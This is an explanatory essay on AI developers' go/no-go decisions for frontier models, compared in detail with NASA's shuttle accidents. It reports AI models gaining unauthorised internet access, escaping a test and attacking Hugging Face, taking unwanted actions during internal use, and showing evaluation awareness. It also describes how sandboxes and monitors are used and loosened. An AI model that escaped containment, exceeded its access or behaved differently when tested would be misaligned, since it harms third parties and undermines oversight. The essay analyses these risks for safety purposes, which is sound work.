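# Go/no-go decisions on powerful, unproven AI systems under time and public pressure

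## What a go/no-go decision is and when an AI developer makes one

A go/no-go decision is a choice, made at a set point, to proceed with a system, hold it back, or proceed with limits. Launch directors face one before a rocket launch, and medicines regulators face one with a new drug. Developers of the most capable AI models have faced them since at least 2019. The person responsible has to decide then, with some test results, some opinions and usually a list of things that nobody had time to check.

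A go/no-go decision is separate from the risk assessment that informs it, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, separates them in the rules set out in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff report on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, internal advisers recommend approval, more tests or stronger protection, and the company's leadership decides. Assessors can honestly conclude that they don't know how risky a model is, but the developer still has to decide what to do with it. Keeping the model switched off while experts study it further is a decision to hold, even if nobody calls it one.

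A design choice also differs from a go/no-go decision in that engineers can revise it quietly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model from its own staff, rebuilt the safeguards and then restored limited access. Its engineers then kept tuning the monitoring software to interrupt people less often. The tuning was a design choice because they could undo it the next day, whereas restoring access was a go decision because the model could then act in real systems, where its actions could have lasting effects. The distinction blurs when engineers loosen a monitor so far that they have in effect removed a limit. A developer could move from "proceed with limits" to "proceed" this way without anyone asking whether it should.

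For now, the developer mostly decides for itself whether to go ahead. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check the claims.

### The vocabulary

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or beyond the edge of what existing models can do. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* (2023) defines the term more strictly, as a model that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Under that definition, nobody has prior experience with a frontier model. Developers train these models by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called *weights*, until the model performs well. Training begins with pretraining, mostly on text, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards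 success.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. Developers run it alongside tests of the safeguards, which measure whether the model refuses requests it should refuse. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the usual methods. Evaluators give the model harmful requests and record its answers, and *red-teamers* try to get past the safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questions. Most of this testing still happens inside the companies that build the models.

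The developer then publishes a *system card*, a document that reports the test results for a particular model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training data, use of the model inside the company, how well the safeguards resist attempts to defeat them, factual errors, and *alignment*, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend and responds to human oversight. It also includes results from outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute. The chapter on severe risks comes after more than seventy pages of other material. Developers normally publish the card when they release the model, so outsiders tend to see the evidence only after the developer has decided to go ahead.

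A *safety framework* is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Such documents began as voluntary promises and now also serve a legal purpose. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a companion framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice.

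In a safety framework, a *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which stricter rules apply. OpenAI has two levels, which it applies to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards during development as well. A Critical finding therefore means that OpenAI faces the go/no-go decision earlier, before the model has any users.

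OpenAI's Astra model shows how a threshold works in practice. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. In August 2026, OpenAI had not established that Astra could do this, but it could not rule it out after preliminary tests, so it paused all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Three months later, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public. OpenAI rated that model Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two categories in its system card, which is quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A developer can therefore still decide "go" after a model crosses a threshold, but the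 decision requires stronger protections, and someone has to judge whether the developer has put them in place.

### The points at which a developer decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, sets out the clearest official scheme, which has three stages. In the research stage, staff train, test and use a model in *sandboxes*, computing environments that restrict what the model can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, it becomes available more broadly to people and organisations. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and at each stage the company evaluates whether the protections, taken together, are sufficient for what the model can do and reach.

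During training, when the developer knows least about a model's alignment, it relies on the sandbox and on monitoring. As the model gains access to more things, the sandbox restricts it less, and the developer has to rely more on alignment and on the controls built into the product. Reviewers at the second gate therefore have to judge whether the model will behave acceptably with some of the sandbox's restrictions removed, which is harder than judging whether the sandbox contained it.

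Three stages give two gates. In practice a developer decides more often than that.

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run, or to make one larger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made this decision in November 2026, when it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that the company would extend it if safety progress by January fell short, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At this stage the model does not exist yet, so the developer cannot test it and has to base the case for going ahead on the state of the safeguards and on guesses from earlier models.

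Developers also make go/no-go decisions while a training run is under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) records a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This documentation would ideally be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system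 is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

Internal deployment comes next, and it is easy to underrate because no customer is involved. Employees may connect a model to the wider internet, to the company's messages and code, and to its internal infrastructure. In a case OpenAI described in July 2026, the company first chose "proceed with limits" and allowed limited, monitored use by staff. It moved to "hold" and paused access after the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI wrote new tests based on those failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows whole sessions rather than single actions. It then checked these changes by replaying a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything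 they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited access. The replay is fairly good evidence for that narrow "go" decision, though the sample was small and OpenAI evaluated its own work.

Outsiders see little of this stage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. Amodei has proposed closing part of this gap with a law that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

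A developer can then open the model to some outsiders and not to others. The practice goes back at least to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI built in 2019 without knowing whether people would use it for things like fraudulent emails. According to a comment it submitted to a US government agency (OpenAI, 2024), the company released the GPT-2 family in steps, a *staged release*, and watched for misuse after each one. It saw no significant misuse and published the full weights. With GPT-3 a year later, it kept the weights and let developers send requests to a model running on its own machines, so that it could widen or narrow access later.

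General release is the decision the public notices. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, after holding back its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The last decision is whether to keep a released model in use or withdraw it. This decision is easy to miss because it has no fixed date. In its framework, OpenAI commits to reassessing safeguards when new evidence emerges. A developer can still restrict a model it hosts at that point, but it cannot take back published weights, because anyone may have copied them. OpenAI gave this as a reason for hosting GPT-3. Publishing a model's weights is therefore, for practical purposes, the developer's final go/no-go decision about it.

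### What "unproven" and "powerful" mean here

A system is *unproven* when nobody can predict from its design how it will behave in real use. Engineers write the procedure that trains a model but not the behaviour that results, so they have to test the model to learn how it behaves. OpenAI describes this difficulty in its post on safety cases, citing the new complexity that emerges at each level of capability as an obstacle to matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

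An unproven system may have been tested extensively, as the length of the Astra card shows. It is still unproven because tests resemble real use only up to a point. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. The long-running model of 2026 often kept trying, and tests built around shorter tasks had given this behaviour little chance to appear. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026, which Kumari summarises, that single-question tests can similarly miss how a model responds after a user has shifted the context over many turns.

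A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of *evaluation awareness*, the ability to distinguish a test from real use, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and reads similar scores on successive models as a loss of ground. That inference seems reasonable, but the size of the loss is unknown because counting signs of awareness doesn't measure how much awareness changes the scores. Still, a good result from an evaluation-aware model is weaker evidence for a "go" than the same result from an unaware one.

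For these decisions, a system is *powerful* when its failure can harm people outside the developer. High test scores alone don't make it powerful, since a program that plays perfect chess can fail without hurting anyone. In July 2026 an OpenAI test of models without their usual safeguards ended with a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and data. One of the models involved was still unreleased. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such cases to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers. The comparison is especially apt because people on the ground get no say in whether the flight takes place.

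A developer can try out an unproven system if it is harmless, and officials can apply known limits to a powerful system if it is well understood, as they do with an airliner of an established type. When a system is both powerful and unproven, real use is the best way to learn how it behaves, but real use is also how it does damage. OpenAI's approach is to start with limited, monitored use and keep the ability to pause. This works if the first failures are small and visible, which nobody can guarantee.

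### A date, an audience and a rival

Three pressures push such decisions towards "go". They need separate treatment because different people can relieve them.

The first comes from a date that somebody set for reasons other than readiness and can usually move. Unnamed sources relayed in Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* said that in 2024 OpenAI invited staff to celebrate the launch before its safety team had run the tests. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

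An audience is harder to deal with, because once customers, investors or the press expect a product, holding it back disappoints them publicly. But they do not always want speed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its training delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. One day's price proves little about why the shares rose, but it is some evidence against the idea that investors always punish a hold.

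The decision-maker has no control over rivals. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has said that its own pause set it back competitively, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

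Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a developer released a model to meet a date, impress an audience or upstage a competitor. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came out two days before Anthropic's shares began trading (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Any of these motives may have influenced the timing, or the model may simply have been ready.

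## How deadlines shorten testing and lower standards

*Schedule pressure*, the push to meet a date whether or not the system is ready, may come from a budget, a marketing plan or a promise to a superior. In cases of real urgency, waiting itself does harm, as when a dying patient loses time with each further day that doctors study an untried drug. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask what gets worse the day after the date passes, for whom, and by how much. If the only consequence is that a manager will have to explain the delay, nobody outside the organisation loses much by waiting.

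Many deadlines have both good and bad reasons behind them. In the autumn of 2002 NASA, the US space agency, had a fair reason to hurry a shuttle launch: it needed to bring a crew home from the International Space Station before they passed an agreed limit of 180 days in orbit. It also had a worse reason, which was that a late flight would have made it miss a construction date it had promised. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the panel that examined the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, found that planners were meanwhile projecting stays of 205 days or longer on later missions, exceeding the same limit to keep construction on schedule.

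Deadlines are also useful. The board accepted that aggressive schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution. In *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (NASA, 2006), the political scientist La Porte goes further, arguing that NASA fails in its mission as much if the shuttle never flies as it does when there is an accident. Deadlines become a problem when everyone keeps the date even though the work has fallen behind.

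### Testing gets whatever time is left

Testers need a nearly finished system, so their work comes last and earlier delays cut into it. Suppose a team plans 16 weeks of building and 4 weeks of testing before a fixed launch date. If the building takes 10 per cent longer than planned, the testers lose 1.6 of their 4 weeks, or 40 per cent. If it takes 20 per cent longer, they have less than a week left. This happens even if nobody decides to cut the testing, as long as the launch date stays the same.

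A short test period also changes what people look for. Testers in a hurry tend to run the checks they already have, which cover the failures they already expect. Searching for unfamiliar failures takes longer and has no obvious end, so it is the easiest work to drop. For a system that nobody has used before, this search is probably more valuable than the existing checks.

Deadlines also encourage *plan continuation bias*, the tendency to carry on with a plan after the conditions that justified it have changed. With a date set, people start to measure progress by the days remaining and may stop asking whether the plan still makes sense.

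NASA's deadline for the International Space Station shows all of this over about two years. A shuttle was due to launch on 19 February 2004 with Node 2, the section that would complete the station's American core. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the date came from a planning exercise in 2001. It was realistic at the time, and managers assumed they would get an extension if they needed one. But the station was over budget and behind schedule, and the White House and Congress had put NASA on a sort of probation, so meeting the date became the way to regain their trust.

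By the late summer of 2002, technical faults had temporarily grounded the shuttle fleet, and most of the slack in the schedule was gone. With the end date fixed, NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Programme managers briefed the head of the agency every month, and more than half of their slides typically dealt with the days of margin left before the Node 2 deadline. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver with a clock that counted down to the date. Employees found it funny because they didn't believe anyone could meet the date, but they understood what headquarters cared about.

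To win back days, managers scaled back some tests at the Kennedy Space Center, relaxed structural inspection requirements, ran more tasks in parallel and had people work through the holidays. They also let training slip. Seven flight controllers on Columbia's last mission lacked current certification, and NASA had scheduled five of them for the next. Staff who found an extra day won praise, and nobody wanted to be the one to say the date was impossible.

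In December 2002 the managers presented a slide that showed a target launch date for Node 2 of 19 February 2004 and a most probable date between 19 March and 19 April. This is a clear example of plan continuation bias, because the managers kept accepting extra risk to preserve a plan they had already concluded would probably fail.

Some senior NASA managers told the board that there had been no undue pressure. The workforce disagreed, and the board concluded that the weight of the evidence supported them. Executives in any field who set a deadline are badly placed to notice how it affects the people below them, so their denials are weak evidence.

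### What people make of a lucky escape

Besides these effects on a single launch, a deadline has a slower effect across launches, because a team that cuts a corner and gets away with it often learns the wrong lesson.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a *near miss* as a good outcome that depended on chance. The shuttle Atlantis had one in December 1988, when debris knocked off one of its heat-shield tiles during launch. The tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna. The shuttle's commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that without the plate the heat of re-entry might have burned through. An engineer could correctly conclude from this flight that debris can nearly destroy a shuttle, or that a shuttle can lose a tile and land safely, but only the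 first conclusion is a guide to the next flight.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations fail to learn from near misses because people, including managers, tend to judge them as successes and then feel safer. They distinguish the risk a person feels from the risk that person would calculate. An engineer might therefore know the failure rate and still worry about it less after a few near misses.

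In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data but had only one group read a paragraph about near misses. That paragraph would be the obvious explanation for any difference in the groups' choices. The researchers also had students enter a vehicle's daily operations on a screen. The students could consult estimates of wheel damage, and they had payoffs at stake.

The 2012 follow-up extended the work to hurricanes and to an oil rig threatened by a storm. Its main result is that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and make riskier decisions. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces this result. The same researchers found that near misses can also spur people to act, depending on how people interpret them. This is decent evidence that people misread near misses, but it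 is not evidence about deadlines, because the researchers varied what people knew about the past and not how long they had to decide.

Surviving a hazard a few times is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable. Large pieces of insulating foam sometimes broke off the shuttle's fuel tank near the struts that held the orbiter. By October 2002 NASA knew of four such losses from one particular spot, and every crew had come home. Suppose that each loss had a one in ten chance of destroying the shuttle, a risk that nobody would knowingly accept. The chance of surviving all four would still be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. Four safe returns are good evidence against a hazard that destroys the shuttle more often than not, since the chance of surviving four of those is at most about 6 per cent, but they are very weak evidence against one that destroys it one time in ten.

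Case histories suggest that people under deadlines use past escapes from harm to justify lower standards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that pressure to maintain the flight schedule made shuttle managers increasingly willing to accept parts that performed below specification, on the grounds that earlier flights had succeeded anyway.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalisation of deviance* in a 1996 book about the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. It is the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. In *Risk in the rules*, an interview with Davies (1996), she described it as behaviour that outsiders see as deviant but that becomes "normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

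Her chapter in the NASA volume explains how competent people get there. When something happens that the design does not allow, engineers examine it, calculate that the system could tolerate even more damage, and approve the next flight. Their approval becomes the precedent for the next decision, so each anomaly looks like a small step from the last, even when it is far from the original specification.

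The warnings were also easy to misread. After a flight with damage there would be one with little or none, and engineers would think they had solved the problem. Some incidents were so odd that a repeat seemed unlikely, while others became so frequent that people took them as a sign that the machine was working as expected. By Columbia's last flight, foam had come off the tank on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had images, although the tank was originally required to shed no debris.

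The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's history of the foam ramp, where the large losses occurred, shows the standard slipping. The board itself discovered two of those losses in old film.

| Flight | What came off the ramp | What NASA did about it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | Logged an anomaly, repaired the tiles, closed the case without addressing the cause |
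| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a patch up to 28 inches across | Logged an anomaly, made vent holes in the foam |
| STS-50, June 1992 | A piece about 26 by 10 inches | Logged anomalies; one office accepted the risk, another denied that there was a safety issue |
| STS-52, October 1992 | A corner 8 by 4 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
| STS-62, March 1994 | A piece 1 by 3 inches | Nothing, because nobody noticed |
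| STS-112, October 2002 | A block 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Assigned an "action", with a due date after the next launch |

The change of label in the last row mattered because when NASA logs an "In-Flight Anomaly", one of its organisations has to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. The agency's photo analysts recommended that label for the STS-112 foam loss. A control board of shuttle managers chose "action" instead and asked the fuel tank team to find the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. The due date later slipped again, until after Columbia's mission, STS-107, so NASA had decided to fly twice before it knew why the foam was coming off.

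Managers approved the flight at the readiness review on 31 October. The manager of the tank project had argued there that the ramp's design had not changed, that experienced people had built it, and that foam had never caused serious damage. The first claim was false, and the builders' experience did not stop foam from coming off. NASA's headquarters safety office had also estimated a 99 per cent chance that the ramp would lose no foam. It got that figure by leaving out three known losses and averaging in the opposite ramp, which had never lost any. The accident board called the calculation "a sleight-of-hand effort" and put the true rate of loss at about one flight in ten.

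Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. After 82 seconds, a piece of foam from the same ramp struck its left wing. The damaged wing failed on re-entry, and all seven crew members died. While they were still in orbit, Linda Ham, the chair of the mission management team, had asked about the foam strike, mostly to find out whether it would delay the next flight, which she was also due to help run.

The board was careful about how much it blamed the deadline. It found that the Node 2 schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including those about the STS-112 foam. The timing is consistent with this, since managers first changed the label in the month when a serious investigation would have disrupted the schedule most. But the habit of tolerating foam loss was much older than the deadline. Vaughan traces it to before the first shuttle flight in 1981, when designers planned for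 damaged tiles as routine maintenance. The deadline therefore cannot explain twenty years of declining standards, though it can plausibly explain why managers took the last step when they did and why nobody stopped to look again.

### Did the managers know they were gambling?

The usual explanation of the Challenger accident was that managers had broken safety rules to launch on time. Vaughan had written about corporate crime and began with the same assumption, expecting to find more of it. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

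Davies recounts that Vaughan spent a year reading some 5,000 pages of testimony and realised about halfway through that she had misunderstood the case. The actions that looked like violations were consistent with NASA's own rules, and the investigators had not understood the language engineers and managers used to discuss risk. She concluded that the accident came from what she later called "mistake, not misconduct". Engineers and managers had come to share a belief that the flaw was acceptable, and following every procedure made them more confident in that belief.

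The way NASA treated other faults is a good argument for her view. It always halted flights for a problem that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Managers willing to risk lives to save a few weeks would presumably have flown with those faults too. Schedule pressure instead displaced the slow, expensive analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be surviving.

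The Columbia emails fit her account less well. Ham wrote on 21 January 2003 that the October rationale for flying with the foam problem "was lousy then and still is". She had attended the October review, where neither she nor the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, challenged the rationale. If she already thought it was lousy, then at least one manager let a flight go ahead on an argument she did not believe. But she may have come to think so only in January, after a large piece of foam had hit a wing.

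The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Challenger commission, observed in a passage quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that engineering often cannot keep pace with a launch schedule under strict criteria. People then alter the criteria, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that they can certify flights in time. On this account, the changes all favour the schedule, though nobody needs to lie. The Columbia board used the word "gambling" in a similar sense, to describe managers who had added so many small risks that they no longer knew the total, which a person can do without realising it.

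The board's report is weaker support for Vaughan than it may appear, because she worked on the board's staff and wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents. Still, her explanation seems the better one for most of the people involved, most of the time. It is also more worrying, because an agency can dismiss a reckless manager, but replacing conscientious people who follow the rules will not help if their successors inherit the same precedents and schedule.

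### Haste in AI testing

Nobody has investigated an AI developer's release decisions as thoroughly as the Columbia board investigated NASA's decisions. Most of what is known comes from journalists, who often rely on anonymous sources, so it matters who made each claim and whether anyone has seen a document supporting it.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-supported case of a deadline putting pressure on safety testing. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three anonymous people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three, complaining about the early plans for the launch party, said, "We basically failed at the process."

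The length of the tests is not really in dispute, though. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous but defending the company, said that the evaluations took a single week, that this was enough to complete them, and that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had lined up human evaluators in several cities and practised for weeks so that it could start as soon as the model was ready. It had also warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. These preparations were sensible, and the team needed them because testing was going to get whatever time was left.

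OpenAI had one precaution that NASA lacked. In April, the preparedness team and company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already tested. The company could then keep its launch date without releasing the new model. This fallback reduces much of the pressure to approve a model despite bad test results, but it doesn't protect against problems that a one-week test misses.

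Lindsey Held, the spokesperson who denied that OpenAI had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and said the company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. Two former employees criticised the company under their own names, but their statements are weak evidence about the test week. William Saunders, who described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates, had resigned in February, before the tests. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote about safety culture in general. Even the unhappy employees expected the model to pass, and nobody in the report claimed that the short tests had missed a dangerous flaw. As with the foam, however, an uneventful launch after a rushed test is poor evidence that the test was long enough.

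The preparedness representative said the team's verdict afterwards was "Let's not do it again", and Held said OpenAI had committed to allow more time in future. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers were getting even less time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says evaluators had just days to examine new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this reckless. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the claims to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described the testing as less thorough, with fewer resources. When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

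If the Financial Times's sources were right, an arrangement that staff regarded as a regrettable exception in the spring of 2024 had become ordinary within a year. This looks a lot like normalisation of deviance. But the comparison with GPT-4 is not quite fair, because testing goes much faster when the tests are already written, and a modest update to a familiar model may need less scrutiny than a new kind of model. The number of days spent testing is also an imperfect measure of test quality. Showing that standards fell would require comparing what the testers checked in 2023 with what they checked in 2025, and the press accounts contain no such comparison.

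OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 under pressure from Google, whose Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's best model on important tests. On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that his memo called for a surge of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, such as agents and advertising. A few days later, Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* cited a journalist's unnamed sources, who said that OpenAI had moved the release forward from later in December because of competitors. OpenAI launched the model on 11 December. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, some employees reportedly asked for a delay so they could improve the model, but they don't seem to have raised a safety concern.

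An OpenAI executive told Fortune (2025) that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. She said the company had worked on the model for many months. Outside customers had also been trying it for several weeks, which suggests that it existed before the memo. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not throw the model together in ten days, but weaker evidence that it did not bring the date forward, because a finished model can still have tests outstanding. The customers, who included a legal software company, were helping to test its performance, which is different from looking for dangerous abilities. So a rival probably affected the date, but there is no public evidence that the change reduced safety testing. *OpenAI’s Code Red* mentions that Google released a version of Gemini 3 called Deep Think only after delays for safety evaluations, so a company in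 the same race could evidently wait a little.

### Warnings before the escapes of 2026

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) alleges that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. They said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the newspaper, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time.

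The New York Times saw messages in which the employees set out their worries, so the warning is documented. The reporters do not say whether they read the executives' reply or heard about it from the employees. The employees, who were not authorised to speak, said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. Two employees also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that managers had dismissed them or acted too slowly. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took any concerns seriously and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. His printed remarks did not address the exchange about the release date. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the lawsuit gives little reason to doubt the messages.

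The harm in this case was of the kind the employees had worried about, but that does not show that the deadline caused it. One would also have to show that the executives would have approved better monitoring if they had had more time, that OpenAI could have installed it before July, and that it would have stopped the models or at least caught them early. The first two claims are guesses, but the third has some support, because OpenAI later reviewed its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time.

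Haste is not the only possible explanation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, blamed very bad security and sloppy training practices. A company can have both without facing a particular deadline, although years of rushing might well cause them. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, and the newspaper reported no ignored warnings or approaching release dates in those cases. All four companies may have been hurrying, or perhaps nobody yet knew how to contain such models, in which case a few more weeks might not have helped much.

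The evidence against haste is therefore weaker for AI than for Columbia, where investigators had the slides, minutes and emails and still wrote "may have". Nothing in the public record traces an injury to shortened testing of GPT-4o, the 2025 models or GPT-5.2. The 2026 break-in had a real victim, and the record includes a documented warning and a reported answer about the release date, but the causal link is unproven. Executives don't need that kind of proof before acting on such a warning. They could have weighed the consequences of releasing the models a month late against what the two employees feared.

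## How announcements, demonstrations and crowds affect the decision

A deadline is harder to move once an organisation has announced it or invited people to watch. Accounts of failed launches often call this "public pressure", a term that covers three different effects. A promise may change what the person who made it wants to do, onlookers may change how well people work at the moment of decision, and an audience changes the consequences of a failure or a cancellation. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

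### Promises and escalation of commitment

*Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a course of action because one has already chosen or announced it. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the best-known experiment on it, in which 240 business students played out an investment decision. Staw varied whether a student was personally responsible for an earlier choice and whether that choice had turned out well or badly. He argued that people may commit more to a failing investment, especially if they chose it themselves.

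An executive who has announced a launch date is in a similar position to the students in Staw's experiment who had made a choice that turned out badly. But Staw varied whether the students were responsible for the choice, not whether it was public, so applying his result to a public promise is an inference.

The finding is also less certain than its fame suggests. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to reproduce it with 365 participants and found no escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects, as a sensible investor would. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists one other attempt, from 2022, with a mixed result. Two replications are too few to overturn decades of research, but they are enough to make Staw's experiment a poor explanation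 of any particular launch.

In a laboratory study of 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that the students escalated their investment for a while and then backed out, and that they escalated less when they had other investments to choose from. If this carries over to product launches, a company with several things to show should find it easier to drop one of them.

Dunegan studied the question in a working organisation rather than a classroom. He found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first one. For a launch, someone other than the executive who announced the date would judge whether the system is ready. He found no support for another common recommendation, to reduce escalation by making the project less likely to fail.

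### What onlookers do to people at work

A crowd might affect a launch team even if nobody has promised the crowd anything. Psychologists have studied how the presence of other people affects performance since the 1890s, when one of them noticed that adolescents wound fishing reels faster in pairs than alone. *Social facilitation* (Bond and Titus, 1983) combined 241 studies covering nearly 24,000 participants. With other people present, participants did simple tasks faster and perhaps slightly more accurately, but they did complex tasks more slowly and made more mistakes.

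The effects were small. In a typical experiment, the presence of others explained between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the variation in results. Suppose two equal groups do a complex task, one watched and one alone, and their scores follow a bell curve. If being watched explained 3 per cent of the variation, a randomly chosen watched person would do worse than a randomly chosen unwatched person about 60 per cent of the time. If it explained 0.3 per cent, the figure would be about 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if being watched had no effect.

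Later research found these effects to be more complicated, but not much larger. van Meurs, Greve and Strauss reviewed 82 studies of movement tasks and found that having other people present generally helped with tasks that depend on physical condition, while results varied for tasks that demand coordination under time pressure. An earlier thesis, *Social Facilitation and Motor Performance*, found that being evaluated lowers performance but the mere presence of others does not. Bond and Titus, however, found that the effects of others' presence had surprisingly little to do with worry about being judged.

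A go/no-go decision is a complex task, and so is most of the checking that comes before it. If the laboratory results carry over, onlookers would make a launch team slightly slower and less accurate. This would matter most during a countdown, when the team can't take extra time to compensate. The experiments measured speed, accuracy and bodily arousal, so they don't show whether a crowd makes anyone more likely to say "go".

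### The cost of failing or cancelling in public

Arithmetic alone can show how the harm from a visible failure should affect the decision. Suppose a launch director rates the harm from a delay at 5 and the harm from a failure at 100, and a delay would give engineers time to remove the risk. The director should go ahead only if the chance of failure is below 5 per cent, because at 5 per cent the expected harm from launching equals the harm from waiting.

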